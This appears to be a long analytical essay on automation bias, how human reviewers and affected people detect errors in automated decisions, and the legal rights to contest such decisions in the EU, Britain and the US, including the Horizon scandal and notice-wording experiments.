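Doctors did better in a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors gave the right leading diagnosis 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the doctors whose recommendations had no planted errors.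 If they did as well as the other group on the three cases without planted errors, they were right in about 62% of the other three. The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the drop may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice.

In hiring, there may be no error for a reviewer to notice in any single case. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 Americans to choose three of five job candidates within four minutes. Four candidates were qualified, two of them White and two from one other racial group, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Without AI advice, people filling well-paid jobs chose mostly White candidates 49% of the time. They did so 90% of the time when the AI recommended only the White candidates, and 9% of the time when it recommended only those from the other group.

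The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so no single choice was a mistake. The bias was in the pattern of recommendations, and each participant saw only a few sets. A recruiter who handles one vacancy at a time would likewise need figures for many vacancies before having anything to report. Doubting the software didn't fully protect people from its influence. When the AI favoured non-White candidates for the well-paid jobs, participants who thought its advice was poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates than people who got no advice.

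These results may overstate how often professionals defer to machines in their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited them, and the other studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker evidence of bias.

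People can also trust a system too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the United States Military Academy and members of the public made an identification, received advice and could then change their answer. Both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. If people like these reported errors, the overseer would have to sort through many false alarms.

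### Errors in plain view

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, beside a list of which of the answer's five parts were correct. The list made the marking error much easier to spot. For some teachers four parts were correct, so the student deserved 8, and for the others only one was, so the student deserved 2. Each teacher read that either a colleague or an AI system had given the 5, and then gave their own mark.

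When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' marks were about 1.4 points from the fair mark if the 5 was attributed to a colleague and 1.6 points if it was attributed to the AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.3 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference. Harsh errors are the kind that resemble a wrongful refusal, so this is some of the best evidence that human reviewers correct a machine's errors less than a person's. The effect is modest, though, since teachers left much of the harsh error uncorrected even when it was attributed to a colleague.

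It is much less clear that the teachers deferred because they thought the AI was impartial. They rated it less favourably than the human colleague, and perceived fairness didn't significantly account for the effect of the AI label on harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of that effect to the AI's perceived ability. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says that when AI is strict, "people read that as competence". But this explanation is hard to reconcile with the teachers' ratings, which put the human as more able in both situations. The teachers also gave those ratings only after choosing a mark.

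The teachers could change the mark in seconds. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when flagging an error takes more work. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Half only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, and the other half also had to enter the right one.

When people had to enter the right figure for each one they flagged, they flagged fewer and let more wrong ones through. Some presumably spotted mistakes but didn't report them, to save effort, while others may have looked less hard because finding a mistake meant more work. They also flagged fewer correct figures by mistake, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference to anyone's performance.

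The kind of error mattered far more than the amount of work. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they could spot only if they understood the rules for what counted. If a system made 100 errors of each kind, reviewers this good would flag 190, of which 31 (16%) would involve the rules. An overseer who relied on their reports would therefore think that such errors made up 16% of the total, when they really made up a third. Svea Ekonomi's scoring is an extreme case of an error that reviewers would struggle to catch, because a clerk who checked the Finnish borrower's score would have found that the service had calculated it as intended.

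### What a report costs

When wrongdoing is obvious, people seem about equally willing to pay to report it whether or not a machine is involved. *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation* (Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants told a human or an AI agent how far to put profit ahead of accuracy when it reported die rolls. Inaccurate reports could cost a charity money. Another 300 people saw the instructions and could pay to flag one, which transferred the instructor's gain to the charity.

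Observers flagged an instruction more often when it was more unethical, but they flagged equally unethical instructions at the same rate whether the agent was a human or an AI. They flagged more instructions to AI overall because people gave AI worse instructions. However, they were reporting a person who had asked for something dishonest, so the result may not apply to a machine's unintended mistakes.

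The experiment's observers also had no job to lose. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* covers a survey report warning that pressure to embrace AI could discourage staff from speaking up, particularly if they fear seeming opposed to innovation. Some staff also use AI tools that their employers prohibit, and more than a third of executives said they couldn't fully see or control which systems staff used. An employee can hardly report a prohibited tool's mistake without admitting to using it. Reporting mistakes can be dangerous even with approved software, as British sub-postmasters found when the Post Office blamed them for shortfalls that its Horizon system had wrongly shown.

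In all of these workplaces, an employee might think the software is biased or inaccurate and still say nothing. Counting how often staff override it would reveal some of the errors they correct but don't report, though not the ones they miss.

### Users who find harm for themselves

Ordinary users have sometimes exposed faults that companies' own tests missed. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site seemed to favour White faces over Black ones when it automatically cropped tall pictures for previews. They posted pictures with the faces in different positions to test this and compared the results publicly. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before release and found none, but it later changed how it used the software.

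Researchers call this *everyday algorithm auditing*. Shen and colleagues observed that such audits grow out of people's normal use of a system, according to *Designing an Intervention Tool for End-User Algorithm Audits in Personalized Recommendation Systems* (2024). In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues used think-aloud interviews, diaries and group workshops to study how users conduct these audits. The societal bias that users had experienced or seen elsewhere strongly guided where they looked and how they interpreted the results. Working with others helped them make sense of what they found.

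This suggests one way that apparent impartiality could reduce reports. A person who has often met prejudice may try a few searches to see whether the software's results are prejudiced too, while someone who assumes that computers are neutral has no reason to check. The same research also suggests that this effect is limited, because a few suspicious users can be enough to uncover a problem. Even if everyone else on Twitter had trusted the cropping software completely, they could still have seen the test pictures. But harms that affect a small group, or that few users would think to look for, may go undiscovered for much longer.

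Users' suspicions can also be wrong. *Designing an Intervention Tool* notes that people who know little about algorithms may begin with vague impressions, and that users bring their own biases. To help with this, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WeAudit*, designed a tool that lets users compare what a generative AI system produces for different prompts, see what others have found, and submit structured reports that people can discuss and verify.

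The method works best when anyone can run the system repeatedly. Twitter's users could upload as many pictures as they liked, but a loan applicant can't send a bank dozens of applications that differ only in her mother tongue. For loans and benefits, staff are usually the only people outside the development team who could run a similar test, and they have the most to lose by reporting a problem.

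### Reputation and experience

No published experiment seems to have compared how many errors people report when they are told a system is objective or reliable with how many they report when told it isn't. The claim that a reputation for impartiality suppresses error reports is therefore an inference. Beck and colleagues found that people with a more favourable view of AI let more wrong figures through, which fits the claim. But they didn't assign those views at random, fewer than half the participants had answered the questions about their views, and liking AI isn't the same as thinking it impartial.

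Changing what people are told about a system may have little effect. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even when told the system was unreliable. Goulas and colleagues recommend experiments that vary a system's track record, the explanations it gives and who is accountable, to see whether reviewers become more willing to override the system.

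Seeing a system make a mistake might lower people's trust in it more than a warning would. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) found in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* that people can judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than identical human ones, and the Toronto participants lost faith in a model after its first visible error. If people then check the next output more carefully, trust would lead them to miss only the system's early errors.

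Beck and colleagues tested whether people catch more of an AI's errors after it has made some early ones. The AI's first three figures were all wrong for half the participants and all correct for the rest, and the two groups did equally well at catching errors in the next seven. But the published design doesn't mention telling anyone which figures were wrong, so some participants may not have known about the three early errors. Everyone had also seen an example of an incorrect figure during the instructions. The experiment suggests that errors people may not have recognised don't make them more watchful, but it doesn't show what happens after an obvious error.

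People who do recognise a mistake may use the tool less. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants who had seen an AI tool make one error bid an average of $0.27 for the chance to use it on a paid task, compared with $0.21 among those who had seen five. Other people keep using it as before. In interviews for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an American medical student described asking a chatbot for investment advice and realising only after a long exchange that it had invented a key figure. Many interviewees didn't see such errors as a reason to use AI less, because it let them do so much else. One said that trust "can't be broken because I never had it in the first place". A user like that may notice many errors but think them too ordinary to report, while people who give up on the tool won't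 see its later errors.

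## What the legal right to contest expects of the person affected

Staff and users report only some of a system's mistakes, so overseers still need to hear from the people it turns down. The law relies on those people too. In the European Union and Britain, people refused by software can often demand that a human review the decision, but usually nobody has to review it until they ask. To ask, they have to know that software made the decision, doubt the result, and know that they have a right to a review.

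Other rules apply whether or not anyone objects. For example, a legislature can ban a practice or require organisations to check their own decisions. Too much trust in machines undermines such rules far less than it undermines a right that people have to invoke.

### A ban and a right to object

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal effects or affect someone in a similarly significant way, as when a website automatically refuses credit. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea behind Article 22 to a 1978 French law, which barred courts from judging human behaviour by automated processing alone.

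An organisation may still automate such a decision when a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must set its own safeguards.

A lender that can use the contract exception is therefore exempt from a ban that protected every applicant, and its duty instead helps only those who object. To object, an applicant needs information. The GDPR requires the lender to disclose that it automates decisions and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the lender can do this when it collects her data, typically in a privacy notice. She can also ask afterwards, and Rijo reports that this is how most people discover an automated decision.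 But the customers in Yalcin and colleagues' research assumed that a human had decided, so they would have had little reason to ask.

She also can't tell whether a person took part in the decision. Under regulators' 2017 guidelines, a token review doesn't count as human involvement, but only the lender knows how thorough its reviews are. If staff do decide, as HMRC says they did when it suspended child benefit, a right limited to fully automated decisions doesn't apply. When the right does apply, the human who intervenes works for the organisation that made the decision. She has to go to a data protection authority or a court for an independent view.

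A 2023 EU directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, sets a better rule for consumer credit. Lenders must tell rejected applicants if their credit assessment was based on automated processing, and how to get a human assessment and contest the decision. The Finnish borrower would have learned this when he was refused credit, but he would still have had to suspect that something was wrong with his score.

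### What two refused customers won

In the first of two important cases, a bank in Germany refused a woman a loan after the credit bureau SCHUFA supplied an unfavourable score. She asked SCHUFA about the data behind it. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on 7 December 2023 that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, people in her position could be left without an explanation of the score, because the bank couldn't give one and the bureau wouldn't have to. The Court also held that Article 22 contains a prohibition, which an organisation can breach even if no individual invokes it.

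The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company, relying on an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet, refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month. On 27 February 2025 the Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind the assessment, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to show the information to the authority or court, which then decides what the customer may see. Three months later, according to Rijo, an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply information that met this standard.

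The Court explained that people need this information to use their right to contest. But both customers had started asking questions before they had a proper explanation. People who are already suspicious get more from the rulings, while everyone else gets the same general notice as before.

### A right to explanation, probably not yet usable

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, also covers some decisions that people make with the help of software. Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when an organisation bases a significant decision on the output of a "high-risk" AI system, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, credit and public benefits. The organisation must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 doesn't require it to reconsider the decision.

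The right to learn more about a decision applies only if the person considers that it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Someone who thinks the software treated everybody alike may well not believe the decision harmed her, in which case the right would not apply.

It isn't clear that anyone can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that an amending law adopted in July didn't change it. The amending law, in the text from the Council of the EU (2026), doesn't change Article 86 but postpones the main rules on high-risk systems in these fields to 2 December 2027. The postponed rules include Article 26(11), which requires organisations to tell people when they use such a system to make or assist decisions about them. So for sixteen months, people may have a right to an explanation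 of the AI's role in a decision, but organisations have no duty under Article 26(11) to tell them that AI was used.

Another provision makes even that right doubtful. For high-risk systems already in use before the new date in December 2027, the Act applies to the organisations running them only if the systems' design changes significantly from then on. A system that refuses somebody in December 2026 is already in use before that date, so on a literal reading Article 86 doesn't yet bind the organisation running it. A court could decide otherwise. Public authorities will have to bring their systems into line by August 2030, but a private lender that leaves an old system unchanged might avoid these duties indefinitely.

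### Uber's drivers

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, objecting among other things that Uber's software was cutting drivers off from the platform. CNIL, the French data protection authority, worked with its Dutch counterpart, which led the investigation because Uber has its main European base in Amsterdam. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros in August 2026. It found that no human had taken part when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings.

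PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that the decision covers 2018 to 2022 and that the regulator separately faulted Uber for not informing drivers adequately. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the fine would be the second largest under the GDPR. Uber said that it would appeal and that its policies include human review.

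These drivers were much better placed to complain than most people refused by software. A blocked driver finds out at once, loses income every day and can compare experiences with colleagues. Even so, an organisation had to bring the complaint, and the fine came six years later.

Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, describes four other drivers who went to court in Amsterdam to challenge the deactivation of their Uber accounts for suspected fraud. In three of the cases, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information or authority to change the result. The court expected Uber to prove that people had taken part, so the drivers did not have to prove what happened inside the company.

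In a related case, six drivers used their right of access to personal data to find out how Uber's systems matched, priced and rated their work. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, to disclose some of the data and explain some of their automated decisions.

### Proposals to loosen the ban

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR, including Article 22, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new wording moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission also wanted the law to state that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision.

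National governments have resisted part of this. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) sets out an April compromise that keeps the prohibition but moves the point about necessity into the preamble. Barczentewicz (2026) regrets the move in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*. He thinks the point was the Commission's most useful clarification of the article, and a preamble guides interpretation but is not binding.

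Turki reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the Commission's proposals to past cases and concluded that Uber could have argued that it needed automated fraud detection to carry out its contracts with drivers. Even if that argument had succeeded, the drivers would still have had the right to contest under Article 22(3). The change would therefore have mattered most for drivers who never objected, because the ban would no longer have protected them. The study also warns that employers could more easily refuse a worker's request for data if the worker wanted it as evidence in an employment dispute.

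None of this is law yet. The governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, and negotiations can begin once the European Parliament agrees on its own, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November, so the 2016 version of Article 22 remains in force.

### Britain and Colorado

Britain has already loosened its own ban. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now automate most decisions that significantly affect people if they provide safeguards, though a stricter rule still covers sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must give each person information about any such decision made about them, and let that person put their case, get human intervention and contest the result.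 Since June 2026 organisations have also had to acknowledge data protection complaints within 30 days.

In one respect, the British wording better protects someone who suspects nothing, because it calls for information about decisions the organisation has actually made about her, whereas a European company can often rely on a general notice. But it doesn't say that the information has to include the reasons. And if Uber removed a British driver in the same way today, making the first decision without a human would not by itself be unlawful.

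| | EU: GDPR | EU: AI Act, high-risk systems | UK since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be told | People whose data the organisation uses for such decisions | People about whom the system makes or assists decisions, from December 2027 | People about whom the organisation has made such a decision |
| Reasons owed | On request, the procedure and principles applied | On request, the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Information about the decision and, on request, the logic involved |
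| Who reviews | Someone at the organisation | Nobody, though people can complain to a regulator | Someone at the organisation |
| Duties if nobody complains | Obey the ban outside its exceptions, and assess risks in advance | Oversee and monitor the system, from December 2027 | Have safeguards in place, and assess risks in advance |

Draft rules for Colorado's law on automated decisions appeared on 6 October 2026. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises graduate student Kerry Thornhill's comment on the draft. The comment deals with disclosure to the person affected, correction of personal data and reconsideration of the decision. Disclosure can reach people who don't suspect a problem, but somebody has to ask for correction or reconsideration.

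Thornhill makes three suggestions that Colorado may not adopt in its final rules. Thornhill wants employers to give the particular reason for a decision, because an applicant who learns only that an employer considered "employment information" doesn't know what to dispute. Thornhill also asks for reviewers with the authority to change the decision, and for records made at the time of what the human actually considered.

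### The case for an individual right

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that the United States should give individuals a right to contest AI decisions, as Europe does. Most American proposals at the time dealt with whole systems, through rules and assessments that applied before anyone was refused anything. Kaminski and Urban wanted to add an individual right modelled on due process, the principle that authorities must give people notice and a hearing before taking away something important.

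A law that gives people a right to contest decisions may prescribe the procedure in detail or leave it vague, and it may or may not say what entitles the person to win. The American rules for credit card disputes are detailed. A 1974 law lists what counts as a billing error and gives cardholders 60 days to report one. The bank then has at most 90 days to resolve the dispute and can't collect the disputed amount in the meantime. By comparison, Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets people contest a decision but doesn't say on what grounds they should succeed.

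Credit cards also show how much a right to contest depends on people noticing errors. A cardholder can spot a false charge even if she thinks the bank's computers are excellent, because she gets a regular list of charges and knows what she bought. A refused applicant has no similar record to check for errors.

In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale raised the related objection that most people lack the time, resources and expertise to make good use of individual rights over algorithms. Free legal help would solve some of that, but it wouldn't help someone with a good case who believes the refusal was right, because she wouldn't look for a lawyer.

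Kaminski and Urban can reply that they want both kinds of rule. Systemic checks do need a right to contest alongside them, because an inspector who examines a system's overall results could easily miss that it has attributed a stranger's car to Bismillah Bee's household. But with this reply they would also concede that a legislature can't treat the right to contest as its main way of finding errors.

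### Checks that nobody has to request

In July 2023 New York City began enforcing a law that makes employers get a yearly independent audit of software that screens job candidates. The auditor compares groups by sex, race and ethnicity:

impact ratio = share of a group selected ÷ share selected in the most successful group

If software passes 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.6, and an audit can reveal this even if no rejected woman suspects anything. A similar audit of Svea Ekonomi's scoring might have revealed that it favoured women, but would have missed the advantage for Swedish speakers because such audits don't cover language.

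The law was meant to work without complaints, but it still relies on a city department to make employers comply, and that department largely waited for complaints. The state comptroller's auditors reported in December 2025 that the department had received only two complaints in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

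Automatic review goes further, because someone re-examines cases without a request. Under England's Mental Health Act 1983, hospitals had to refer many detained patients to a tribunal after six months if the patients hadn't applied to one. Reviewing every refused loan this way would be expensive, but an agency could review a sample. Suppose it wrongly decides 500 of 10,000 cases and receives 40 valid challenges, as in the example at the start. If experts re-checked 500 cases chosen at random, they would find about 25 errors, fewer than the challengers do. But the agency would estimate its error rate at about 5%, give or take two points, instead of the 0.4% it would get by counting valid challenges.

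Collective claims still need somebody to suspect a problem, but a few people can act for everyone. The GDPR lets non-profit organisations complain on people's behalf, as the Ligue des droits de l'Homme did, and member states may let them act even if nobody affected has asked them to. Since 27 July 2026, consumer organisations have also been able to bring representative actions under the AI Act, though these will be of little use until more of the Act's duties apply. These actions are for consumers, so they wouldn't help workers like Uber's drivers.

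### The presumption that computers work

The GDPR gives people extra protection when a machine makes decisions about them. But under English rules of evidence, courts presume that a computer was working properly unless somebody produces evidence that it wasn't.

Parliament had once required, under a 1984 law, that anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial show that the computer had been operating properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended abolishing this requirement. It cited the view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by someone entering wrong data. The repeal took effect in 2000, while the Post Office was installing Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system in its branches.

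Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, showed shortfalls that didn't exist, and the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmasters who ran the branches. Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Bridlington, called the helpline 91 times about the shortfalls at his branch. The Post Office sued him, and in 2007 a judge concluded that Horizon's logic was correct. Castleton had to pay about £26,000 plus £321,000 in legal costs, which bankrupted him. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, another sub-postmaster, of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

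Prosecutors still had to prove theft beyond reasonable doubt, but the presumption meant they didn't have to prove that the accounts were right. A defendant who blamed the computer had to point to some evidence of a fault. But Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of Horizon's bugs, and the helpline told many callers that nobody else was having trouble. Uber had to show the Amsterdam court what its reviewers had done, whereas the sub-postmasters had to cast doubt on a system they couldn't inspect. Some pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a theft charge.

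Castleton and Misra knew they hadn't taken the money, and they said so rather than defer to the machine. But the courts trusted the machine, so Castleton and Misra's disbelief didn't help them.

A collective claim by 555 people, led by Alan Bates, finally exposed the faults. In 2019 the judge found that bugs could cause false shortfalls and had done so, and that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs took most of it, leaving about £20,000 per person. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, and found that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems.

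Most of those convicted still didn't appeal. By January 2024, courts had overturned fewer than 100 of more than 900 convictions. Parliament then passed a law that quashed hundreds at once, without anyone having to apply.

It is debatable how much of this the presumption caused. Under the old rule, the Post Office could have called a witness to say that Horizon was working, and if it had still hidden the bugs, the court might have believed the witness. To address this problem, the barrister Paul Marshall and a group of computer scientists and lawyers proposed in 2021 that anyone relying on computer evidence should first have to disclose the system's known faults and then, if those cast doubt on the system, prove that they hadn't affected the evidence.

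Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption, though the consultation didn't itself change the law. The ministry suggested exempting routine material such as text messages and breathalyser readings, so that prosecutors wouldn't have to prove in every drink-driving case that the device worked.

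## What a decision notice should say

A right to contest a decision does little for someone whose refusal letter gives her no reason to use it. Rewording the letter costs little, but lenders and agencies can easily misjudge whether the new wording helps. Readers may like the new letter but miss a mistake in it, and appeals may rise because more people who were rightly refused are appealing. A better test is whether the wording increases challenges to wrong decisions more than challenges to right ones.

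An explanation can help people decide whether to appeal and make their case if they do. In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), one American participant said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." Another pointed out that an explanation might show there was no reason to appeal.

### Valid and unfounded challenges

In an invented example, an agency refuses 10,000 people, 500 of them wrongly. With its present letter, 10% of those wrongly refused challenge the decision, as do 2% of those rightly refused. The agency tries two other letters, one that adds a general warning that its software makes mistakes and one that gives the specific reason for each refusal.

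| Letter | Wrong refusals challenged | Right refusals challenged | Valid challenges | Unfounded challenges | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present letter | 10% | 2% | 50 | 190 | 21% |
| General warning | 20% | 6% | 100 | 570 | 15% |
| Specific reasons | 25% | 2% | 125 | 190 | 40% |

Specific reasons clearly pass the test. The warning does not, because it doubles the valid challenges but triples the unfounded ones, so a smaller share of challenges is valid. Proportional increases are a better guide than percentage points because they determine whether that share rises or falls. The warning adds ten points to the challenge rate for wrong refusals and only four to the rate for right ones, but the agency makes 19 right refusals for every wrong one. The warning therefore produces 50 more valid challenges and 380 more unfounded ones.

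The agency might still want to send the warning. About 12% of the 430 extra challenges expose an error, whereas re-checking refusals at random would find errors in 5% of cases. An agency with spare reviewers could reasonably accept the extra challenges. If its reviewers already have a backlog, the unfounded challenges will delay people with good cases.

### Warning people about bias

Choi and Chao tested a general warning about AI bias in Study 5, their last experiment. The 1,092 participants, mostly Europeans and Africans, imagined a dispute at work that cost them a bonus. For some, a human resources manager made the decision, and for others an AI system did. Both worked from the same company manuals. The remaining participants read about the AI system along with a warning that organisations train AI on managers' past decisions, so the AI can learn to repeat managers' biases.

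Participants rated the AI significantly fairer than the manager, but the difference was not significant when they read the paragraph reminding them of bias. Choi and Chao conclude that such a reminder reduces the AI's advantage. They may be right, but their published figures don't establish it.

The difficulty lies in how they coded the groups for their regression. They gave the manager's group a value of −1 in both comparisons, so each coefficient measures a group's distance from the average of all three groups, not from the manager. The coefficient was .14 for the AI and .01 for the AI with the warning. Distances from an average add up to zero, so the manager's must be −.15. The gaps in perceived fairness are therefore:

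AI over manager = .14 + .15 = .29

AI with warning over manager = .01 + .15 = .16

AI over AI with warning = .14 − .01 = .13

The .13 is the effect of the warning, but the article doesn't report a direct test of it. Choi and Chao present a second analysis as that test, but its coefficient (.01) and p value (.8616) are the same as in the first. Although they changed the coding, the coefficient still measured how far the warned group was from the average.

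If the groups were about equal in size, each gap has a standard error of roughly .10. The .29 would then be clearly significant, but the .16 and the .13 would not. The data would be about equally consistent with the warning having no effect and with it removing most of the AI's advantage.

Any effect on acceptance was probably small too. The same arithmetic suggests that the warning lowered acceptance by about .09 points through its effect on perceived fairness, so the doubling in the invented example looks optimistic.

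Study 5 also can't show whether the people a warning encourages to contest a decision are the ones who were wrongly refused, because participants had no way to tell whether the decision about the bonus was correct. There is reason to doubt it, since everyone gets the same warning, which doesn't help anyone work out whether her own refusal was a mistake. At best it might encourage someone who already suspects a mistake.

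### Four ways to explain a credit decision

Researchers at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British lenders, ran a test much closer to the right one. In *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), 8,860 British adults saw five invented credit card applications. They imagined being each applicant and chose whether to accept or challenge the decision, earning money for correct answers.

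The lender had rightly approved one application, rightly refused another and wrongly refused the other three. In one wrong refusal, the algorithm had counted a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have. In another, it had used only a debt collection account and left out an income of £180,000. In the third, it had left out an income of £280,000.

Belton and colleagues randomly gave each participant one of four kinds of notice. One listed all the data available to the algorithm, with its source and the average for past applicants. Another listed only the factors the algorithm had considered, how important each was and whether it had helped or hurt. A combined notice gave the factors along with their sources and averages, and the longest added the exact rule the algorithm had applied.

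| Share who challenged a refusal that | Data available | Factors considered | Combined | Combined, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| was right | 6% | 5% | 7% | 7% |
| used wrong data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| relied on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| ignored a relevant factor | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |

Adding the rule to the combined notice did not significantly affect challenges to the correct refusal, but it reduced challenges to all three wrong ones. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it and stopped asking whether the rule was a good one.

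If the three kinds of error were equally common, participants would challenge about 73% of wrong refusals after seeing the available data, and 61% after seeing the combined notice with the rule. At those rates, a lender with 500 wrong refusals would receive about 60 fewer valid challenges if it used the longer notice, and no fewer unfounded ones.

The list of available data may have worked best partly because it showed the £280,000 income next to the average for past applicants, £43,166. The notice also said that the algorithm didn't always consider everything on the list. The tables in the other notices didn't include income, so participants had to look at the applicant's profile and spot that the algorithm had left it out.

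A lender whose main problem is bad data might choose the notice about factors instead. It did two points better than the list of available data when the data were wrong, but an average of 8.5 points worse when the reasoning was wrong. Assuming the two kinds of bad reasoning are equally common, the notice about factors would bring in more valid challenges only if wrong data caused more than about four fifths of wrong refusals.

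A lender that asked customers which notice they liked would probably have chosen the worse one. About 78% of those who saw the rule said they had enough information, compared with 62% of those who saw the list of available data. Those who saw the rule were also slightly more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, but they were worse at recognising one.

Real applicants would challenge far fewer than 90% of wrong refusals. Participants could challenge a refusal with a click, and they had the applicant's correct details in front of them. A real applicant might have to request a credit file to find out whether it contained a stranger's debt. Real applicants would also want the card whether or not the lender was right, so they might be more inclined than participants to dispute a correct refusal. In the two cases of bad reasoning, the refusals were wrong only according to the researchers'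 simplified model of who would miss payments.

Every notice in the trial invited applicants to challenge the decision, so the trial can't show what effect the invitation had. Under the wording in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), applicants could challenge the decision if they thought something was wrong with the algorithm's part in it, but the lender would reconsider only if they gave a "valid, appropriate reason". That condition might put off people with weak cases, or people with good cases who don't know what counts as valid.

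### A sentence that reduced complaints

Companies can also explain what an algorithm is for without saying why it refused a particular person. *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* (Tomaino, Abdulhalim and colleagues, 2020) tested this with an online shopping platform whose algorithm blocked purchases if it classified buyers as having too little money in their accounts.

INSEAD Knowledge's *How to Appease Your Customers After Your Algorithm Rejects Them* describes a company that usually told customers it had blocked their purchase because of "customer-related issues". For one in seven of 16,399 blocked purchases, the researchers added a sentence saying that the company did this to ensure its customers' financial well-being. Every customer who got only the usual message contacted customer support. Those who also got the extra sentence were 7.4% less likely to, which works out at roughly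 170 fewer inquiries.

This is rare evidence of what people do after a real refusal, and it shows that a vague sentence can reduce complaints. But the published results don't separate mistaken blocks from correct ones. The sentence gave customers who did have enough money nothing to check, so there is no obvious reason it would discourage only unfounded complaints. Still, customers who saw it were no less likely to complete their purchases, which suggests that few of the inquiries it prevented would have got a blocked purchase through.

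In one of the team's online experiments, participants unexpectedly had to answer extra questions. Even those told that the researchers had singled them out for additional unpaid work were more satisfied than those given no explanation. An agency that chose its wording by customer satisfaction could easily end up with an explanation that doesn't help anyone find an error. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that an agency should give the actual reasons for its decision, not a justification written afterwards to discourage appeals.

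### Advice for next time and grounds for a challenge

In the survey reported in *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (2022), recent job applicants wanted to know why they had failed and what they could do to improve. Advice on how to succeed next time, called recourse, is different from evidence that the decision was wrong.

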